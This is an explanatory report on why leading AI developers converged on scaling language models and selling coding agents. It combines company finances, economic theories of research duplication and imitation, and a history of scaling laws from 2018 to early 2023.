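# Why leading AI companies pursue the same strategy: scaling, the sale of automated work, and the race between developers

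## The companies, the shared strategy and the possible explanations

Frontier developers are companies whose general AI models are among the most capable available. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, Meta and xAI spend heavily to stay in it, and several Chinese companies follow close behind. They started out with little in common. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory, Google's main AI team came from a London start-up whose programs learned to play video games, and Meta ran social networks. Most of them now do much the same thing, training ever larger general models and selling them as agents that do well-paid work, starting with software.

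Convergence is the process by which companies that began with different research or business plans come to hold similar ones. It matters because companies that build the same product for the same buyers compete directly. That competition can become a race, in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second, and a company in a race has a reason to move faster and check its work less.

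### The companies and their money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, and its chatbot ChatGPT turned it into a consumer company in late 2022. *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, lists four sources of income: business services, consumer subscriptions, usage fees and, lately, advertising. In remarks reported in November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that business customers now bring in more than half of this income (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*). Investors still cover a large shortfall. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) put revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November and the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 at $45 billion.

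That $50 billion is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It can be much higher than what a company has earned. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Four such quarters would total $40 billion, but revenue in the previous quarter was only about $7 billion.

Seven former OpenAI researchers and managers founded Anthropic in 2021, with AI safety as their declared purpose. Most of its revenue comes from businesses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company took in that $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that nearly half of its revenue flows through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also compete with it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half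 revenue*, reported that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September.

Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Most of Google's revenue comes from search advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened an AI laboratory in 2013 and also relies on advertising for its revenue. The technology analyst Evans (2026) noted in March that Meta planned to put more than half of its 2026 revenue into capital spending.

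Musk started xAI in 2023, and it now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of about $1.2 billion, while the AI unit lost about $2.5 billion (虎嗅网, *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元*, 2026, citing the company's prospectus). The AI unit has since also begun renting out compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Anthropic alone agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month. By October SpaceX had reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh's *AI* (2026) attributes to the AI business.

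Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba pays for its models with money from online shopping and cloud services, Tencent with money from games and messaging, and ByteDance with money from video advertising. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and has relied on investors and projects for government bodies and companies. A hedge fund owns and finances DeepSeek. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, started in 2023 with venture capital.

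### What they build and how they charge for it

Half of the shared strategy is scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power and data, in initial training or in later stages.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The first stage of training uses text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The penalty is close to zero if *p* is close to 1, and about 4.6 if *p* is 1 percent. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. By a common approximation, this training takes six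 arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a developer who doubles both the weights and the tokens pays for four times the computing.

After this stage, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts it towards attempts that score well. This method is cheapest for verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, such as fixing a bug, where tests show whether the fix works.

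The other half of the strategy is to sell agents for high-value work. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Given a goal, the model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result. The model then uses the result to write the next command, and this repeats until it determines that the job is done. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, plans, writes, tests and corrects programs in this way. Anthropic says its office counterpart, Claude Cowork, opens files and works through other applications (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

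High-value work means tasks for which employers pay a lot in total, because wages are high, there are many workers, or both. Programming qualifies mainly because its wages are high. The technology reporter 赵 (2026), in *腾讯、阿里、字节的两场仗*, puts the number of programmers worldwide at 30 million and the number of knowledge workers at a billion, which is why office agents came after coding agents. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* estimated the business market for coding agents alone at $9.8 billion to $11 billion a year as of April 2026.

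Developers charge in three main ways. Consumers pay a subscription. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Claude Max at $100 to $200. Programmers and companies that connect their own software to a model pay for each token the model reads or writes. Large customers can also sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate. Some developers also sell advertising.

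Charging by usage suits agents, because a model that works for hours reads and writes far more than one that answers a question. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage fees and the rest from subscriptions, according to the Chinese outlet 极客公园's reading of the company's accounts, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). Employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each user on Anthropic's business plan who did not use Claude Code, and about twenty times as much for each user in the heaviest 5 percent of those who did. Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users as a marketing expense.

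Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. This is a secondhand account of one unnamed company, but a fixed subscription could not have produced such a bill.

### Three levels of resemblance

Companies can converge in research method, in product, or in stated long-term goal, and one kind of resemblance does not guarantee another.

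Before mid-2025, according to 赵, the large Chinese developers trained general language models much as the American ones did, but their product differed because a good part of their coding business consisted of custom projects, with teams working at the client's offices. A company can also sell a similar product without training a frontier model. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, does this with a coding agent designed much like Anthropic's.

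The companies' methods may also be less alike in their details. Every company named above trains on text and code, but the proportions may differ considerably. Huang Tiejun, who chairs a Beijing AI research institute, told 赵 that code supplied more than a third of Anthropic's training tokens. Huang does not work at Anthropic and the figure may be off, but a difference of that sort would be a difference in research strategy that a description such as "large language models" does not capture.

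Long-term goals are the easiest to compare but the least reliable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's mission statement is very similar. Both are too broad to commit either company to much. More specific goals are more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The consultancy SmarterX noted that OpenAI is working on a fully automated AI researcher.

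### Six explanations

Since 1929, economists have had formal models of why rivals make similar choices. There are six possible explanations for the AI companies' shared strategy, and they make different predictions about which companies act, when they act, and after what events.

The companies may have adopted the same strategy because they faced the same technical facts. If larger models reliably perform better, and code is the easiest paid work to train a model on, competent teams will discover both on their own. We would then expect them to make similar moves independently, at about the same time and soon after the enabling result appears. Vaughan (2026), in *The Great Convergence*, followed more than a dozen coding agents, found the same basic pipeline in all of them, and attributed it to the hard constraints of a shared problem. But he compared finished products in April 2026, long after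 each team could have tried the others' products, so copying would have produced the same pattern. Simultaneous launches are better evidence. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released products for managing teams of agents (Ars Technica, *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots*, 2026). Neither could have built its product in response to the other's launch that day, though both may have been responding to something earlier.

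If shared beliefs spread by people changing employers explain the common strategy, companies that exchange staff should resemble each other more than companies that do not, and they should commit to the strategy before it earns anything. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* attributes one such belief to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that automated programming is the quickest way to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Anthropic seems to have held this belief for years. 赵 cites a company history in which the reinforcement learning team was already building a platform in early 2022 to train models that complete software tasks on their own. But Anthropic published that history in July 2026, after the bet had succeeded, so documents from 2022 would be stronger evidence. Hiring the right person also does not always transfer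 the method. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and in Evans's judgement still failed to break in with its own models.

If customer demand drives strategy, plans should change once buyers start spending, and products should change more than research methods or long-term goals. Companies that depend on advertising should change later than those that depend on business sales. Brockman's memo to OpenAI staff in December 2026 fits this explanation. Constantin reports that he told them to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, to value early revenue more than later revenue, and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. China is harder to explain this way, because demand was visible there for a year or more before companies responded. Code applications ranked high in Chinese procurement records as early as 2024, according to someone at Baidu's cloud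 business whom 赵 interviewed, but the big companies there still kept their coding teams small and, as one developer recalled, rather idle.

If companies are imitating each other, their plans should change soon after a rival's success becomes public, and they should copy particulars as well as the general direction. When they come to admire a different company, they should copy that one instead. A Zhipu employee told 赵 that before mid-2025 Zhipu did whatever OpenAI did, including image and video generation, and that programming looked like a small niche by comparison. SmarterX credits Claude Code with a chain reaction at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The order of events supports that explanation, but it supports customer demand equally well, because a rival's success also shows companies what customers will pay for. The evidence of imitation is clearer at xAI. Its engineers spent months training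 a coding model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude (a technique called distillation) and continued through personal accounts and an intermediary after Anthropic cut them off, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026).

The cost of compute could push companies toward the same strategy regardless of what they believe. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and few kinds of work could ever bring in that much. If cost is the explanation, the companies' strategies should become more alike as compute spending grows, and research without a likely buyer should lose its funding first. The similarity should also be strongest among companies with the least outside income. Google and Meta can pay for unusual choices with advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors. If Google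 and Meta have converged just as far and as fast, cost explains less of the similarity than it appears to.

Selection could explain the shared strategy even if no company copied another or changed its mind. Developers may have made many different bets, with only those who made one particular bet staying at the frontier. If so, the companies that entered should have had varied strategies, those that remain should have similar ones, and individual companies should rarely have changed plans. Evans compares AI models to computer chips, where the number of leading companies shrank with each generation. He wrote in March 2026 that Meta had fallen behind the frontier and spent billions trying to return, that Apple might have given up, and that Microsoft and Amazon had never reached it. These examples only partly support the selection explanation, because Meta and Microsoft tried to do what the leaders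 were doing and did it less well. Stronger evidence would be companies that left the frontier because they had chosen a different strategy.

All six explanations can be true at once. A technical result may make coding agents possible, a company with a prior conviction may build one first, customers may pay for it, rivals may copy it, and the size of the compute bill may determine how quickly they have to. The explanations also overlap in what they predict. Imitation and customer demand are the hardest to separate, because both predict that companies will move after a rival does well. Dates help distinguish the explanations, as do statements that companies made before they knew the outcome. Evidence from China also helps, because Anthropic restricts access there, so a Chinese developer that turns to coding agents is not simply chasing customers it has lost to Claude at home. This report weighs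 the explanations against the record from 2018 to December 2026.

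## Why rivals choose the same research: economic theory from 1929 to 2026

The oldest formal model of why rivals make similar choices comes from *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929), which describes two shops on a main street. Both sell the same good, which costs them nothing to produce. Buyers are spread evenly along the street, and each buys one unit whatever the price. A buyer pays the shop's price plus the cost of carrying the good home, and chooses the shop where the total is lower.

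Each seller is fairly sure of keeping the customers between it and its end of the street, and competes for those between the two sellers. The street has length *l*, seller A is a distance *a* from the left end, seller B is a distance *b* from the right end, and carrying goods one unit of distance costs *c*. When each seller has set its best price given the other's, B's profit is (*c*/2)(*l* + (*b* − *a*)/3)². This rises with *b*, so B gains by moving towards A. In Hotelling's example, the street is 35 units long, *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 1, so A earns 648 and B earns 578. If B moves three units inward, both earn 612.5, a gain of 34.5 for B and a loss of 35.5 for A.

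If A can move too, both shops end up near the middle of the street. Buyers at the ends then carry their goods about half its length. If the shops stood at the quarter points, nobody would carry goods more than a quarter of its length. Distance can stand for any quality on which buyers' tastes differ, such as the sweetness of cider. Hotelling thought the same tendency explained why American political parties were so alike, and why Methodist and Presbyterian churches were too.

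Hotelling's conclusion requires that sellers can stand side by side without starting a price war. He recognized this problem but treated it as minor. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that it invalidates his conclusion. When the shops are close, either seller can win every customer by undercutting slightly, so no pair of prices is stable and the profit formula no longer applies. If the cost of carrying goods instead rises with the square of the distance, stable prices exist for every pair of locations, but they fall to zero as the shops meet, and the sellers move to opposite ends of the street. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, returned to Hotelling's assumptions and had the sellers choose locations first and prices second. Their sellers settle about 27 percent of the way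 in from each end, close to where a planner would put them.

The tendency Hotelling described, for rivals to become alike, is therefore strongest where nobody competes on price, as in elections. AI developers charge programmers by the token, and buyers can easily compare prices, so two developers with interchangeable coding agents would risk the price war that Hotelling played down. His model also leaves out research, since its sellers already know how to make every version of the good.

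### Rivals who pick the same project

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) builds its model on the facts that a research project can fail and that a second discovery of the same thing adds little to the first. The following example uses invented numbers.

Two firms compete for a prize of 100 and split it if both succeed. Project A succeeds with probability 0.5. If both firms choose A, they use the same method, so they succeed or fail together. Project B, a less common approach, succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of A.

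If both firms choose A, each has a 0.5 chance of collecting 50, so each expects 25. If one firm moves to B, it has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of succeeding alone and collecting 100. There is also a 0.15 chance that both firms succeed and it collects 50, so it expects 15 + 7.5 = 22.5. The rival still on A has a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of succeeding alone, so it expects 35 + 7.5 = 42.5.

| A firm's expected earnings | Rival on A | Rival on B |
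|---|---|---|
| Firm on A | 25 | 42.5 |
| Firm on B | 22.5 | 15 |

Each firm expects to earn more from A whatever its rival does, so both choose it, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.50. If one firm chose B instead, that chance would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Switching would lower that firm's expected payoff by 2.5 and raise its rival's by 17.5, because the rival would no longer have to share the prize every time it won, but the firm has no reason to count its rival's gain when it chooses.

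If B's probability of success is *p*, a firm alone on B earns 75*p*, so it will move there only if *p* is more than one third. But its move would raise the chance that somebody succeeds whenever *p* is above zero. If the two projects cost the same, the public would therefore want the firms to work on different projects for any *p* above zero, but the firms will stay on the same project if *p* is below one third.

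In Dasgupta and Maskin's general model, the possible projects lie along a line. The closer two projects are, the more their results rise and fall together. Costs rise with distance from the middle of the line, because unusual methods need unusual materials. The public benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner receives the full value of that result. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that, under these conditions, firms choose projects that are too close together. They also analyzed a success-or-failure version, much like the example above, in which every project costs the same but unusual ones are less likely to work. Firms still choose projects that are too similar in this version, provided that a lone winner earns at least as much as two joint winners earn between them. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics, like firms, work on projects that are far too similar.

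The result depends on the unusual project being worse or more expensive. If B also had a 0.5 chance of success, a firm alone on it would earn 37.5 and would need no encouragement to leave A. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) likewise found that neither firms nor society care about similarity for its own sake. So this mechanism can explain why AI developers all chose scaling only if scaling already looked better than the alternatives when they chose it. The way the prize is shared then determines how promising an alternative has to be before anyone tries it.

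A firm's choice also depends on how the projects' chances of success are related. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance. If either A or B might work but never both, a firm alone on B never has to share the prize. It earns an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30, more than the 25 it would get by staying on A, so it moves to B. Developers who think that either scaling or an alternative could work, but not both, therefore have more reason to pursue different approaches than those who think that both could work.

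### Easy problems and crowded ones

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, firms take different routes to one goal. AI developers also choose between goals, such as a coding agent and a system for designing drugs. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, modelled such choices and found that firms race to make easy inventions of lower value. A firm without rivals could leave these inventions for later, but a firm with rivals may lose them by waiting.

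Bryan and Lemus also found that firms take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. Suppose one discovery is worth 100 to the public, but the finder keeps only 10 because others can copy it. Another, equally difficult, is worth 40, and the finder keeps 30. A firm will work on the second. Governments would struggle to correct such choices, because they would need to know the value of inventions that nobody has made. In a version of the abstract printed by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warn that patents and prizes may leave the public worse off than no policy.

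Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) leaves out both effects. In its basic model, all problems are equally hard, and inventors receive the full social value of what they find. But the number of researchers is fixed, so when too many work in one area, other areas have too few.

Their small example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher solves a given problem with probability 3/8, and two researchers on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. The second researcher to join the more valuable problem therefore adds 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 to the expected value of the work on it. But the two share the reward equally, so the newcomer expects 0.75, half of which is taken from the colleague's expected reward. Working on the other problem would bring the newcomer an expected reward of only 0.375, so both researchers choose the more valuable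 one.

With a single period, crowding onto the more valuable problem does no harm in the example, since the total is 1.5 either way. If the researchers can work for a second period, a planner would start them on different problems, for a total of about 2.55 instead of 2.50, because a valuable problem that stays unsolved can still be solved later. But researchers who choose for themselves crowd together, because each expects 1.25 from doing so and about 0.90 from moving to the lesser problem.

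The crowding is wasteful because a 10 percent increase in researchers raises the chance of discovery by a smaller percentage in a crowded area than in a less crowded one. If the percentage were the same everywhere, competition would distribute researchers correctly. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculate that the loss can reach about 20 percent even if researchers never move on to a second problem. *Innovations, Innovators and Knowledge Transfer*, a project summary that makes the same argument, puts the loss from misdirected research at orders of magnitude more than the loss from doing too little research. These estimates come from stylised models, and nobody has measured the losses in real laboratories. Patents do not prevent the crowding because they protect only solutions, so anyone can still work on an open problem.

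Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that the waste in their model may disappear under Bryan and Lemus's assumptions, which are that researchers can switch problems at no cost and never duplicate each other's work. The best plan is then for everyone to work on the most valuable problem and move on together. So the fact that many AI companies are working on coding agents doesn't prove waste. We would also need to know how much of their work overlaps and what their researchers and chips would otherwise be doing.

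Competition can also push firms away from research that pays off late. In Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress*, a firm that invents something ahead of its time may see a better version replace it before it earns anything. Firms therefore prefer technologies that are profitable now, and too few work on alternatives that will matter later. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds AI research assistants to a model of this sort. The assistants make ambitious combinations of distant ideas easier, but they also speed up rivals, so each invention earns money for a shorter time. Under some conditions, firms in the model become more ambitious as AI takes over the first research tasks and less ambitious once it does most of them. The paper tests this with simulations, not company data. AI developers are an obvious group to study for this effect because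 they increasingly use their own models for research.

### Imitation when nobody knows what works

Firms in these economic models know their chances of success, but research laboratories often have little idea of theirs. Sociologists have a theory for that situation. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become more alike even as their managers try to change them. They drew on research into publishers, public television and arts organisations.

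They argued that some organisations become alike because they answer to the same government or depend on the same source of money. Others become alike because they hire people whose professional training gave them the same ideas about how to do the job. When managers cannot tell which methods lead to success, they copy an organisation that looks successful, since copying costs less than searching for an answer. Employees who change jobs can also spread an organisation's methods without anyone intending it.

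In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture forty years later, Powell (2023) set out when the theory applies. If fierce competition eliminates poor performers, selection makes organisations in the same niche similar, and the theory is not needed to explain the similarity. Imitation matters when competitive pressure is weaker, the organisations belong to a well-structured field, and success is ambiguous or unpredictable.

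AI developers meet this last condition only in part. They quickly learn how their models score on tests and how well their products sell, but they know very little about which research will matter in five years. Uncertainty should therefore lead them to imitate each other's long-range plans more than each other's products, and such imitation should be most common before any product has succeeded. A company that copies a rival's coding agent after seeing how well it sells is responding to evidence. Zhipu's habit of following OpenAI into image and video generation, as its employee described it, is closer to the kind of imitation DiMaggio and Powell meant.

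In his lecture, Powell lists objections he would raise if he were reviewing the paper today. One is that the same pressures might also explain why organisations differ. He also asks when organisations copy a leader and when they copy their peers. Unless one knows in advance whom a company will copy, it is easy to explain almost any resemblance afterwards.

A company can also follow a rival without copying anything it does. According to a history of the transistor quoted by Dasgupta and Maskin, by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have built one merely from knowing that it was possible. Engineers who hear that a competitor's agent can fix bugs unaided likewise learn that this is possible, even if they never see how the agent works. Because they must still work out how to do it themselves, imitation is hard to separate from independent discovery.

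### Replacing workers or assisting them

None of this explains why the shared project is the automation of jobs. Economists who study directed technical change treat both the amount and the kind of technology that firms invent as responses to profit. A new tool can take over a worker's tasks, or it can help the worker do more or do something new.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), argued that firms have too much incentive to replace workers with machines. The US tax system taxes spending on wages more heavily than spending on equipment and software. Employers also often pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so dismissing a worker saves the employer more than it saves society. For example, a worker might cost an employer 60, including 10 in tax, and be able to do work worth 50 in another job. A machine that does the same work for 55 saves the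 employer 5, but society now spends 55 on work that used to cost it 50. Acemoglu and Restrepo also blamed the large technology companies, whose business models and research culture favour removing people from the process.

Erik Brynjolfsson, in *The Turing Trap* (2022), traced part of the problem to how researchers define success. Since Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950, many have tried to build machines that match people, and such machines can replace them. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work around new abilities. Brynjolfsson's larger worry was that workers replaced by machines lose the power to demand a share of the gains, so a society that automates too much may find it hard to turn back.

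Developers can also charge more for automating a job than for assisting the worker who does it. An assistant that lets a programmer on $100,000 a year do 20 percent more work is worth roughly $20,000 a year to the employer, while an agent that does the whole job is worth up to $100,000. Every developer faces the same wages and much the same taxes, so these incentives could push them all in the same direction even if none copied another.

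The main reply is that automation also creates demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept this in their earlier work, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, and new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. If agents take over half the work of writing each program and the lower price leads customers to order three times as many, programmers have 50 percent more work than before. If customers order only one and a half times as many, programmers have 25 percent less.

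The line between replacing and assisting workers is also less clear than the argument implies. Satellite navigation automated route-finding, which made experienced taxi drivers' knowledge less valuable and allowed many other people to drive taxis.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how strongly customers respond to lower prices and whether people will keep an advantage in new tasks. Past experience supports the optimists on new tasks, but earlier machines could not learn most new work as it appeared. General models might be able to, and their developers are trying to make sure they can. If the developers succeed, cheaper production would still benefit consumers but would no longer guarantee work for the people replaced.

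### When rivals should differ

Small changes to the example with projects A and B can make the firms choose different projects. Suppose that two winners sell identical products and cut their prices until each earns 40 instead of 50. If both firms choose A, each now expects 20, while a firm that moves alone to B expects 15 + 6 = 21, so one of them moves. A firm gains by moving to B whenever two winners would earn less than about 43 each.

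Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, used a general model and found that more intense competition leads firms to develop a greater variety of projects and goes with less duplicated research. This is compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's result, because they compared competing firms with an ideal planner, whereas Letina compared stronger competition with weaker. Competition can increase variety and still leave too little of it. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both took in billions of dollars in 2026 from overlapping products, so sharing the market has not yet eliminated the prize, at least as measured by revenue. A severe price war over coding agents would give both a stronger reason to pursue different projects.

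Firms with different skills should also make different choices. A company whose staff could raise B's chance of success to 0.4 would earn 30 from B and leave A to its rival. Acemoglu thinks that having researchers with different interests and abilities partly corrects excessive conformity, because some of them will work on things that do not maximise profit. When researchers move often between the same few companies, those companies' skills should become more alike.

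Separate customers can lead firms to choose different research or the same research. If B has its own buyers, who would pay 100 for it whatever happens with A, a firm working on B earns 30, and the two firms choose different projects. But if the second firm's customers want the same thing as everyone else and cannot buy it from the first firm, the second firm can choose A and keep the whole prize whenever it succeeds, which makes choosing A worth 50. A Chinese developer whose customers cannot easily get Claude is in roughly this position, so it risks less by building a close copy than an American rival does.

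## 2018 to January 2025: from different research programmes to one method

In 2018, none of the leading laboratories treated large language models as its main project. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach programs to play games, on the theory that general intelligence would come from agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. Its AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go, and AlphaStar beat professional players of the video game StarCraft II in matches shown in January 2019. DeepMind also worked on science, and in December 2018 its AlphaFold program won a contest in predicting protein shapes.

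OpenAI worked on games and robots. Its system OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, and that October its robot hand, trained in simulation, solved a Rubik's cube. A much smaller project had produced GPT, a language model with 117 million weights, in June 2018.

In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly every language model since. Google used one such model, BERT, to improve its search results, but it did not release its chatbots, Meena (2020) and LaMDA (2021). Two of Meena's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company. Meta's laboratory, under Yann LeCun, studied images, speech and translation, published its research and gave away its software. LeCun doubted, and still doubts, that predicting text could lead to human-level intelligence.

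OpenAI's stated goal already concerned paid work. Its April 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described this as a new mission, since the company had begun by asking how AI could best serve humanity. Under the charter's definition, a system could beat every human at Go and still contribute almost nothing to the goal. The definition did not specify a research method, and OpenAI's best-known results over the next eighteen months still came from Dota and the robot hand.

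### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave OpenAI a reason to concentrate on one approach. The researchers trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text, and varied the depth and width of the networks. The loss, which is the average penalty for predicting the next token badly, depended on the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. Depth and width made little difference within a wide range.

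The relationship was a power law. If a developer divides a computing budget *C* between weights and text in the best way, the loss is

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05,

where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the formula gives these results:

| Computing, relative to the start | Loss | Typical probability given to the token that comes next |
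|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |

These returns are poor by most standards, because each step in the table costs ten times as much as the one before and lowers the loss by less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that doubling the number of weights or the amount of training text lowers the loss by only a few percent.

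The returns were predictable, though, which is rare in research and mattered more to anyone deciding whether to pay for a bigger model. A laboratory could train a series of small, cheap models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of a run a thousand times larger. OpenAI later did this for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing, and how many problems the model would solve in part of a programming test from runs that used at most one thousandth.

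Rivals could also read the paper by Kaplan and colleagues. It implied that a competitor with ten times their budget would probably have a better model, and that catching up would depend more on money and engineering than on a secret idea. In the example of projects A and B, firms converge on A only if it already looks clearly more promising than B. The paper provided evidence that scaling was such a project, and investors had no comparable evidence for robotics or game-playing.

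In May 2020, GPT-3 provided the main evidence that a lower loss, though no guarantee of a useful product, might lead to one. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without further training. OpenAI began selling access to it a month later. In 2021 the company disclosed that it had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, explained that other fields had more data to learn from.

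Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computing to add weights. With ten times as much computing, a developer following their formula would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) corrected this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that weights and text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. They attributed part of the difference to how the earlier experiments had slowed learning over the course of a run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

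To test their rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on nearly every test than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, with roughly the same amount of computing. Developers elsewhere soon adopted the new proportions, and in 2023 Meta trained the smaller versions of its Llama models on even more text than was optimal under Hoffmann's rule, because small models are cheaper to run.

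Google described PaLM, with 540 billion weights, in April 2022, and Meta released OPT, an open imitation of GPT-3, in May. Both models, like Chinchilla, came out months before ChatGPT, so the laboratories settled on a common research method before any of them had a hit product. One would expect this if they were responding to the same technical facts. But OPT was openly a copy, and the spread of Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size shows how a published result can make laboratories more alike without any contact between them.

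### Investors before customers

OpenAI needed money for larger models well before it had anything to sell. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, beneath its non-profit board. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the new structure was meant in particular to raise more capital. OpenAI's announcement named Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures among the investors. The company capped its first investors' profits at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI still described itself in its tax filings as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the programmer Simon Willison, who compared the mission statements year by year. In 2018 it had dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans from the statement.

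Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. Two months earlier, Altman had told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it might make money, and that it would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. The investment therefore rested on a shared belief about where the research would lead, rather than on customer demand.

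Anthropic's founders brought their belief in scaling from OpenAI to a new company in 2021. Four of the seven were among the ten people who had written the scaling paper: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it existed because it believed AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and might not go well. The founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety but kept its research method, and the two companies resemble each other partly because the same people shaped both.

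ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, changed what the companies did with their models. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February and combined its two research groups in April. It already had large models and chatbots, so it copied only OpenAI's decision to release them. Anthropic had also held back its first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and kept for safety research. It began selling Claude in March 2023, once other companies' models were nearly as good.

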